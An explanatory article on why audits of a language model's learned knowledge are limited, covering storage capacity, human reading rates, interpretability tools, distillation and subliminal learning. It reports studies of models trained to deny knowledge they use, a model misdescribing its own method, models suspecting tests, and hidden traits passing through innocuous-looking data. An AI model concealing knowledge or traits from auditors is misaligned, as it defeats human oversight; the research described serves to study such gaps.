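# Limits on auditing what a deployed AI model has learned

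## What it means to audit a model's knowledge

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Before releasing a model, a developer trains it on a vast body of writing, from which it picks up facts, methods and habits that nobody lists. Learned knowledge is information a model picks up this way that can shape its outputs, whether or not the model can state it. An audit is an organised attempt to find out what a model has learned or is disposed to do, and to report the result to people. Auditors may work for the developer, a regulator or an outside firm, and they increasingly rely on automated tools.

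Unlike inspectors of bridges or aircraft, auditors of a language model have no design to start from. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, people design only the training process. The model's capabilities come out of that process, and in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms behind them.

### How training stores knowledge without an index

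A model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Its responses depend on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that describe the connections inside the network. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains how the parameters get their values. Nobody knows how to choose good ones in advance, so developers start with random numbers. The model then tries trillions of times to predict the next word of a snippet of text, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely.

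DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose parameters the Chinese company DeepSeek has published, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its main training run covered 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The training algorithm adjusted the parameters after each batch of up to 94.4 million tokens. If every batch were that size, the run would take roughly 350,000 adjustments, each adding together corrections from some 70 million words of unrelated text. The sum does not preserve which document contributed what. The report names broad categories of text, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, but does not catalogue the text itself.

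Unlike a database, a language model doesn't store each record at an address or keep an index for finding it. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about these systems, explains that the model has no lookup strategy of its own. A product may add a web search, but the search results may not match what the model would have produced on its own.

A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, while its activations change with every token. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer (one stage of its processing) for one token, and a neuron is a single computing unit in a layer, with one activation value per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each of which takes in a list of 7,168 numbers, so a single token produces at least 437,000 numbers. The parameters hold everything the model has learned, and the activations reflect the part relevant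 to the text it is processing. Researchers with full access can read both. Quanta compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain along with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation".

### Facts, skills and beliefs about the situation

An auditor might look for different kinds of knowledge, which leave different traces. The target could be a stored fact, such as the capital of Texas, or a skill, such as a method for solving equations. It could also be a belief about the current situation, such as a guess that the user is a woman or that the conversation is a test.

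The difference between facts and skills shows up in the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The factual questions drew on mostly separate sets of documents, and the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there. Instead, the same documents tended to influence every mathematical question of a given type, and many of them demonstrated a procedure, such as code that calculates a slope. This suggests that an auditor can hope to match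 a fact to a sentence in the training data, while a skill may have no such sentence behind it. However, the experiment covered only three simple kinds of mathematics and a small sample of the training data, so it does not settle how models acquire harder skills. A model may also arrive at a method that no auditor would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only afterwards.

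A model forms beliefs about the situation as it reads. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. They used a tool that turns activations into text, and its descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This helped them find faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. Inspecting the parameters before the conversation could at best have revealed the habit learned from such examples, because the model had not yet formed the belief about this user.

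### Stored, used and stated knowledge

Knowledge is stored if it is in the parameters and could shape some output, and in use if it is shaping the current one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, sends each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks, so processing a token uses about 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3%. Knowledge is stated if the model puts it into words when asked. Researchers call knowledge latent if the model uses or represents it but does not state it.

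Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, give a clear example of a model using knowledge that it does not state. They further trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on 500 examples of first-person questions with answers that always suited a user of one gender. No example mentioned the gender outright. They also trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender. On two-option questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the original model scored at or near chance. The retrained model did about as well as the original did with the gender written into the prompt. When asked directly, the retrained model replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

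Here the researchers built the gap on purpose, but gaps also arise in ordinary training. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel computations, one that approximates the total and one that determines the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without those explanations to guide it.

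Asking a model whether it knows something is therefore a weak test, because the model can deny knowledge it has or claim knowledge it lacks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) includes a question whose answer was lignite. When "Do you know the answer?" came before the question, the original model said it did not know, while a version with further training consistently gave the right answer. On another question, the original model said it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer to the "do you know" version. These two examples do not show how often either failure occurs.

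### Four places to look

An auditor can examine a model's outputs, activations, weights or training data, and a fact such as Austin being the capital of Texas appears in a different form in each. The developer determines which of these the auditor can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box access" to mean that auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, and "white-box access" to mean that they can also see weights and activations and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box access" covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

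One way to audit a model's knowledge is to examine its outputs. If an auditor asks "What is the capital of Texas?" and the model answers "Austin", that is good evidence that the model can state this fact when asked in those words. It doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer if the question were rephrased or came up in the middle of a long task. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. Casper and colleagues add that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand a model completely from its outputs, so auditors rely on rules of thumb to choose which inputs to try.

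**Activations.** Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is. The researchers found features (directions in the model's activations that each stand for one concept) representing that Dallas is in Texas, followed by others representing that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. The swap shows that the model was relying on the intermediate step, which appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

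Activations can also carry more information than the outputs do. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge of a fact as the share of answer pairs, one right and one wrong, in which the right answer gets the higher score. A model with full knowledge of the capital of Texas would score "Austin" above "Houston", "Dallas" and every other plausible city. The study scored answers to about 1,700 questions in two ways, first with the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words and then with a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. Across three small open models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge in relative terms, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. But activations show only what a particular text has called up, so an auditor may find no sign of Austin in them if nothing in the text concerns Texas.

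**Weights.** A model's weights exist whether or not anyone prompts it, and in principle they contain everything it has learned, including Austin. But no parameter is labelled with that fact. Researchers have copied activations from one prompt into another to pinpoint where a model keeps certain facts, but Quanta reports that even with strong evidence for one location, editing another can sometimes change what the model knows. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks, so the parameters that produce Austin in answer to a direct question may not be the ones that produce it in another kind of exercise.

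**Training data.** The trillions of training tokens include many sentences that name Austin as the capital. These show that the model had the chance to learn the fact, but not that it did. A search of the data can also miss things the model learned. In the experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, no training example stated the user's gender, but the model inferred it. It is possible to link an answer to its sources, but Ruis and colleagues note that ranking all the training documents for a single question takes about as much computation as the original training, so they worked with a sample.

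### Targeted audits and coverage

A targeted audit looks for a specific item or danger. It might test whether a model tailors its answers to a guess about the user's gender, or whether it can give working instructions for a weapon. An audit can instead aim for full coverage, where coverage is the share of a model's learned knowledge that the audit has examined. Nobody has a list of everything a real model has learned, so the total needed to calculate that share is unknown.

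How severe the limits on auditing are depends largely on whether people want to check for a specific piece of knowledge or list everything the model knows. An auditor who already knows the capital of Texas can confirm that a model knows it by asking one question. Listing everything is harder because the auditor would have to find each item without being told to look for it.

Ruling something out falls in between, and it is hard to do. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from a model for each question. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one, so a thousand failed attempts did not show that the knowledge was absent. A targeted audit that must conclude "the model does not know this" therefore takes on some of the difficulty of full coverage, even though its subject is narrow. It also misses any danger that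 nobody thought to name.

### Volume, dispersal and the missing answer key

Three limits keep auditors from fully accounting for what a model knows. One is the volume of material, since a model learns from far more than people can read, and interpreting its internals is slower than reading. Anthropic said in 2025 that its tracing method took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of tens of words, and even then captured only a fraction of the computation. At three hours each, 10,000 such prompts would occupy one person for about fifteen working years. A targeted audit avoids most of this work by leaving nearly everything unexamined. Automated tools could reduce the work for both full and targeted audits, if people have grounds to trust the results.

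A separate problem, which more reading time would not solve, is that knowledge does not divide neatly among the parts of a network. Sharkey and colleagues describe single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that models fit in extra concepts by letting them overlap. Quanta reports that researchers have also found independent clusters of components doing exactly the same job, and have seen other components take over when they switched one off. So if an auditor disables part of a model and the model still answers "Austin", the disabled part may still have held the fact.

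The last limit is the lack of an answer key. Gekhman and colleagues could check facts such as the capital of Texas against Wikidata, a public database, but there is no key for what a model believes about its situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot check their tool's readings of whether Claude suspects a test against the truth, because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. They checked instead that the readings rose on transcripts of tests and fell when they rewrote the inputs to look more realistic. That is reasonable indirect evidence, but it cannot confirm any single reading. Cywiński and colleagues planted the secret themselves, so they could score every guess. An auditor of a product in public use does not have the answers in advance, and when a search finds nothing, the auditor cannot easily tell whether there was nothing to find or the method missed it.

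## How much a model stores and how fast people can read

The amount a model has learned is the only limit on auditing that researchers can quantify. If a model stored little enough for people to read it all, an audit could at least aim for full coverage.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, so a birth city drawn from a list of 200 carries about 7.6 bits. Nobody knows how many bits of fact a commercial model's training text contains, so experimenters train small models on invented data whose information content they choose.

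### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each person has a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The birth date carries 16 bits of information and the pronoun carries one. The place of work adds none because the employer determines it. Excluding the name, the facts about each person total 47.6 bits. A program wrote six sentences per person, choosing among 50 templates for each fact and shuffling the order, so the same paragraph was unlikely to appear twice in a model's training. The researchers trained models from scratch on this text alone.

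To find out how much a model had absorbed, they did not simply count right answers, because a model can be half sure. They looked at the probability it gave to the true value at the point in the sentence where that value belongs, and ignored filler such as "received mentorship and guidance from". If a model gives probability p to all of a person's true facts together, it holds 47.6 − log₂(1/p) bits about that person. A model that is certain of everything earns the full 47.6 bits, and one that guesses evenly among all the possibilities earns nothing. Names add a little more. The total is:

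bits stored = N × log₂(N₀/eᵃ) + N × log₂(S₀/eᵇ)

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of facts. The model's average losses on names and on facts are a and b, where a loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the truth. A proof shows that, apart from small terms, a model's parameters must hold at least this many bits to reach those losses on random data. Dividing by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

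When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters peaked at storing just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. If the biographies required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned them almost perfectly. Models built with the architectures of LLaMA and Mistral, two open models, stored about the same amount, as did a version with a whole class of layers removed.

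A separate group, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), got a similar figure in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They built models that pass each token through the same layers several times. These models combined facts much better than ordinary ones, but both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. A model can therefore become more capable without storing more facts for an auditor to read.

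### When models store less

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from training in which each fact appeared 1,000 times. With 100 appearances, Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 1 bit. The number of appearances can differ from the number of passes through the data, since one pass over a large web crawl might show a model the capital of the United States a million times and an obscure fact once.

Developers often shrink a finished model by quantization, storing each parameter in fewer bits. Cutting parameters from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect on the facts stored, but cutting them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

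DeepSeek-V4-Pro and many other large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains specialised sub-networks called experts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. Its storage per parameter, counting all parameters, was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 times lower when each appeared 100 times. An auditor estimating how much a model stores should therefore count all its parameters, not only those used for a given token.

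Clutter in the training text reduced capacity more. In one test, seven-eighths of the tokens described people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 appearances, it fell by a factor of 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text also greatly reduced the loss. Web text contains a lot of clutter, so a commercial model may well store less than 2 bits of rare facts per parameter.

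Questioning a model also does not always reveal the facts it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model to answer questions about half of the imaginary people, then asked it about the other half. Models trained on varied biographies of each person mostly answered correctly. But in the pair's earlier work, models trained on only one fixed biography per person could complete the original sentences yet answered almost no questions correctly. An auditor relying on questions would have concluded that these models had stored almost nothing about those people.

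### Random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reached a higher figure by training on meaningless data. They define memorisation through compression. A model has memorised a text to the extent that having the model lets someone encode the text in fewer bits. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, encodes a text to which a model gives probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits.

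The training sequences were 64 tokens long, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore takes 11 bits to encode and each sequence takes 704, with no patterns that could shorten the encoding. If a sequence can be encoded in only 4 bits with the help of a trained model, the model must store the other 700. The researchers added up these savings over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 complete sequences.

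Models of different shapes stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the number of bits used for each parameter increased capacity by only 9%. The main estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues call their measurements a lower bound because training does not necessarily find the best possible parameters.

They also describe the earlier figure of 2 bits as an estimate made "via quantization", but Allen-Zhu and Li describe measuring 2 bits on models trained with 16-bit numbers and quantizing those models afterwards. A more likely reason for the gap is that the two experiments count different things. When a model is trained on random strings, every token counts towards the total and there is nothing else to learn. A model trained on biographies must also learn English sentence patterns and connect each fact to a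 name however the sentence is worded, but only the facts count. The parameters used for this other learning add to the parameter count but not to the bits counted, which lowers the number of bits per parameter.

Training length may matter too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so each sequence in a 16,000-sequence dataset appeared about 128,000 times, compared with 1,000 times in the biography experiments. These explanations are inferences from the two designs, and neither experiment isolates their effects. For an audit of facts, 2 bits per parameter is the more relevant figure, while 3.6 is closer to a model's raw capacity to store anything.

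Real text, unlike random strings, contains patterns that a model can learn. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on small sets of web pages memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised individual passages less and relied more on general patterns. With enough data, it could complete passages from its training set no more often than passages outside it.

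Commercial models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store one bit for every 520 training tokens. A model like that cannot contain a full copy of its training text, although it may still reproduce passages that appeared many times.

### Estimating the size of closed models

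Many developers keep parameter counts secret, so an outside auditor cannot estimate a model's capacity by multiplying parameters by bits per parameter. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate a model's size from the facts it can recall. The test has 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity according to which of six reference models could answer them.

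Li gave the test to 93 open models whose sizes are public, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. When he left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 either way. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

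That is the revised estimate. The first version, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion and circulated widely online. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious faults. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a level to zero, contrary to the original paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot. Also, 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan presented this figure as evidence of how much the estimate depends on choices in the method, not as the model's true size.

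Li accepted the criticism and replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revision drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. It is more careful, but only two of the model sizes used to fit its line are a trillion parameters or more, and the leading closed models are probably that large.

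Refusals distort the estimates further. If wrong answers carry no penalty, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a cautious model looks smaller than it is. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On questions at the fifth level of obscurity, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the time and the older one 15%. Li thinks most of the difference is due to caution, but a test based only on outputs cannot confirm that the newer model still has the facts.

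Two broader findings are more secure than the size estimates. Among open models of the same size, newer ones recall about as many obscure facts as older ones, even though scores on reasoning tests have risen quickly. Sturgeon and Chan tried several ways to overturn this result in the first version and failed. The result suggests that better training has not noticeably increased the number of rare facts stored per parameter, which gives some support for applying storage figures from older models to newer ones. Li also found that a mixture-of-experts model's total size predicts its factual knowledge better than the number of parameters active for each token, which is consistent with the biography experiments. Sturgeon and Chan agree that total size is the better predictor but think its advantage is smaller than it looks.

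The test also shows how hard it is to guess which facts a model has stored. For the 345 computer scientists in the test, two standard measures of academic prominence together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised them. Li's explanation is that a model learns a fact when many documents state it, and few documents may state a particular fact even about a famous subject. For example, models often recognise the name of a well-known bridge but can't give the year it opened.

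### How fast people take in information

Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) reviews 190 studies and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about four a second. Speech conveys information at a similar rate. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared recordings of people reading the same short texts aloud in 17 languages. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable produced fewer syllables a second, and the overall rate averaged about 39 bits a second.

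If a written word carries about ten bits, a reader at Brysbaert's average speed also takes in about 40 bits a second. That is probably too high, since a common estimate for English is roughly one bit per letter, which would put the reader closer to 20 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) gives a still lower figure of 10 bits a second for human behaviour as a whole. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second, and each keystroke carries about one bit. Other demanding tasks, such as memory contests and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, give similar rates. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather around a billion bits a second.

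The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the 10-bit figure leaves out the constant unconscious control of the body, such as keeping one's balance. This is a fair criticism of a figure for the whole brain, but balance does not help anyone read a model's contents. A more important problem for auditing is that the figure measures what people do, not what they take in. Someone who reads a biography and marks it "harmless" has taken in dozens of bits and produced one. Forty bits a second is therefore the better starting point for a reader, and 10 is a useful pessimistic case.

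### Reading a trillion parameters

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and each holds 2 bits. The model then stores at most 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. A person reading 40 bits a second would need 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds to read it all, or about 6,900 working years of 2,000 hours each. In a forty-year career, they would read about 0.6% of it.

The result depends on the assumptions, so the table changes them one at a time.

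| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Bits read per second | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 40 | 6,900 |
| Capacity measured with random strings | 3.6 | 40 | 12,500 |
| Each fact appears only 100 times in training | 1 | 40 | 3,500 |
| Parameters cut to 4 bits | 0.7 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Reader limited to the rate of human behaviour | 2 | 10 | 28,000 |
| Facts written out as prose biographies | 2 | 3.5 | 79,000 |

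The last row accounts for how inefficiently ordinary prose records facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biography is 54 words long and gives 47.6 bits of information about the person. An average reader takes nearly 14 seconds to read it, which works out to 3.5 bits a second. The starting case assumes that someone has already rewritten everything the model stores in a form as dense as the reader can absorb.

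Reading the training data instead would take much longer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, which would take one person about 870,000 working years to read at 238 words a minute. Reading what its 1.6 trillion parameters store, at 2 bits each, would take about 11,000 working years.

### How far the comparison holds

The storage figure is the weakest part of the calculation. The largest models in the main biography experiments had half a billion parameters, 2,000 times fewer than the model in the example, and were trained only on facts written in a uniform style. Rare facts and cluttered text in the training data would lower the figure for a real model. But the 2 bits cover only facts such as names and birthdays. Skills and habits also take up space in the parameters, and an auditor may care about them more. Even so, every row of the table is far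 beyond what one person could read in a lifetime.

In the starting case, an organisation with 6,900 readers could finish in a year. That would be expensive, but a large company or a government could afford it, so volume alone doesn't make full coverage impossible. Dividing the reading is a larger difficulty, because each person would see only a tiny fraction of the material, and the readers might all miss that harmless-looking facts from their different shares add up to something dangerous. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has made the related point that machines can share what they learn far faster than people can.

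The calculation also treats the model's stored knowledge as text, which it is not. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer from nearly full models, much more knowledge disappeared than that layer's proportional share. They compare the arrangement to a safe with combination locks. Readers could not divide such a model by layers and expect each part to make sense, so someone would first have to translate it, and human reading speed can't be used to estimate how long that would take.

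Finally, full coverage may be the wrong goal, because most of what a model stores is harmless, such as the birthdays of footballers. No one has measured how much matters for safety, but suppose, for illustration, that it is one part in 10,000. That would be 200 million bits, which one person could read in about 1,400 hours, or eight months. A team of ten would need less than a month.

That estimate covers only the reading. Someone would first have to find the right 200 million bits among the other two trillion. Questioning the model would miss facts that it refuses to give or cannot produce when asked. A random sample of one-thousandth of the store would take seven years to read and would contain, on average, one-thousandth of the dangerous material.

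## How knowledge passes between machines and between people

No one person could review everything a large model stores, so an audit depends on passing knowledge from the model to people and then between people. Geoffrey Hinton argues that people are far worse than machines at passing on knowledge.

### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton explains that a digital model's software is separate from its hardware. The model's parameters are numbers, so an engineer can copy them onto any compatible machine and get exactly the same model. A person's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between particular neurons. No two brains have the same neurons or wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware.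 People have to pass on knowledge through education instead, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". The learner watches or listens, then adjusts their own connections until they can produce similar results.

He has put rough numbers on the difference. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as saying that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weights. Notes on his argument by the blog Jason vs the Noise (2026) put the figure for people at roughly 100 bits per sentence. That figure is second-hand but plausible. A 16-word sentence takes about four seconds to read, which gives 25 bits a second, within the range of 20 to 40 estimated above for a reader. By these numbers, one exchange between machines carries as much information as ten billion sentences, which would take a person about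 5,600 working years to read.

### Averaging weights

Developers use weight sharing to train one model on many machines at once. They load an identical copy onto each machine and give each copy different text. The training algorithm calculates from each copy's text how much to change each parameter. The machines then exchange these changes, average them for each parameter, and apply the averages to every copy.

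Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in two copies of a model. The text one copy processes would raise it by 0.03, and the text the other processes would lower it by 0.01. Both copies apply the average, an increase of 0.01, so they move to 0.51 and remain identical. After many rounds, each copy reflects text that only the other processed. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

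Averaging works only if each parameter has the same role in every copy. If two models start training from different random numbers, the first neuron might respond to French and the second to German in one model, and the reverse in the other. Averaging their weights would produce two neurons that each respond partly to both languages, so the merged model would lose a distinction that both originals could make. Models from different companies usually don't have matching lists of parameters. Hinton's comparison therefore applies to copies of one model. An unrelated model has to learn from another's outputs, much as one person learns from another.

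Machines also learn far fewer bits than they exchange. The DeepSeek training run described earlier involved roughly 350,000 adjustments. If copies of a trillion-parameter model exchanged a trillion bits at each adjustment, they would exchange 3.5 × 10¹⁷ bits in total. A model of that size can store only about 2 × 10¹² bits of fact, so the copies would exchange about 175,000 bits for every bit the model could keep.

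Engineers use this redundancy to send less data. With gradient compression, machines send only the largest changes, or round each change to a few bits. DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind, lets each copy make hundreds of adjustments on its own before exchanging anything. Models trained in these ways can perform about as well as models whose copies exchange every change in full, which means that much of the traffic in ordinary training is repetition or noise.

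This correction narrows the gap between machines and people but doesn't close it. If only one bit in a thousand carried new information, a single exchange would still pass on a billion useful bits, the equivalent of ten million sentences or about five and a half years of reading.

However, comparing bits ignores how useful each one is. An auditor might learn more from the short sentence "The model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test" than from a billion bits of weight changes. Fast copying also doesn't improve the auditor's own understanding. Developers could copy an auditing AI system, and the copies could pool their findings by averaging, but that would only move the knowledge into another machine, and someone would still have to extract it in words.

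### Learning from outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The two models don't need matching parameters, so distillation can work between models of different designs. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the student's and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the difference.

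Take the text "The largest city in Texas is". Suppose the teacher gives Houston a probability of 90%, Dallas 6%, San Antonio 3% and Austin 1%, and treat each name as a single token. If the student trains only on text that the teacher has written, it receives one token drawn from these probabilities, and nine times out of ten that token is Houston. The average information in such a draw is the entropy of the distribution:

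H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ≈ 0.6 bits

A draw of "Houston" doesn't show that the teacher assigned Dallas twice the probability of San Antonio. The full distribution gives all four probabilities at once. The student would need about 9,900 draws to estimate Austin's 1% with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points.

Training a student on tokens drawn from the teacher and training it on the teacher's full distribution aim at the same result. With teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q, the first method minimises −log q(x) for a drawn token x, while the second minimises −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is the average of the first quantity over every token the teacher might produce. With unlimited draws, both methods would lead to the same student. Using the full distribution removes the random variation that comes from sampling.

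An auditor who can only read a chatbot's replies also sees only one sampled reply at a time, so a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably not appear in a few hundred conversations. Access to the model's probabilities would help, but there are too many for a person to read. Many models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, so the full probabilities for a page of 500 tokens would be a list of more than 50 million numbers. A student model can train on all of them, but a person needs a program to pick out the few worth seeing.

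Even with good access to the teacher, the student may not learn everything that matters. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) evaluated eight methods for stopping models from relying on misleading shortcuts in their training data, using models of five sizes. Ordinary distillation did not consistently pass on the correction, and in many cases the student relied on the shortcuts more than its teacher did. The correction carried over best between models of similar size. Starting the student from the teacher's weights was one of three changes that improved the results. An auditor who finds that a teacher doesn't rely on such shortcuts therefore can't assume the same of its student.

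### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Distillation can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the teacher's outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models to find out when the effect occurs.

The researchers instructed a teacher model to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything besides numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. They trained a student on these examples, using a copy of the same model that had never received the instruction about cats. They gave the student 50 prompts such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and counted the replies that contained "cat". In some versions of the experiment, the student strongly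 preferred the teacher's animal, although it had been trained only on lists of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the result. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) summarises the theorem as covering a single training step and requiring the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. The reasoning is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

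Call the shared starting parameters θ₀. Training the teacher to prefer cats moves its parameters a small distance ε in direction d, the direction that strengthens the preference fastest. The teacher's parameters are now θ₀ + εd. Its outputs change on other inputs too, including lists of numbers, by approximately εJd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The student is still at θ₀. The quickest way to close the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is to move in the direction εJᵀJd. The dot product with d shows whether this also moves the student towards a preference for cats:

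d · (εJᵀJd) = ε‖Jd‖²

A square cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the student's step never weakens the preference, and strengthens it whenever the teacher's training changed the outputs on those inputs. The numbers need no connection with cats for this to hold, but the teacher and student must start from the same parameters. With different starting parameters, the student would have a different J, and the gap in outputs would reflect every difference between the two models, so the result would no longer be a square.

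Real training takes many steps, and the student usually sees sampled tokens instead of full outputs. In Nief and colleagues' version, the teacher also got its preference from an instruction rather than from training. The theorem therefore helps explain the effect but does not predict its size. Jürß and Liò describe later work on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. One study found that the student kept moving towards the teacher's trait over many steps, and another found that the two networks need only compatible final layers, not identical starting parameters.

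### When the effect appears

The results on open models were much less regular than the theorem might suggest. They depended heavily on LoRA, a way to retrain a model with less computation. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two thin tables, whose width is called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, 0.4% as many as in the original table. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never passed on. The effect faded at very low or very high ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

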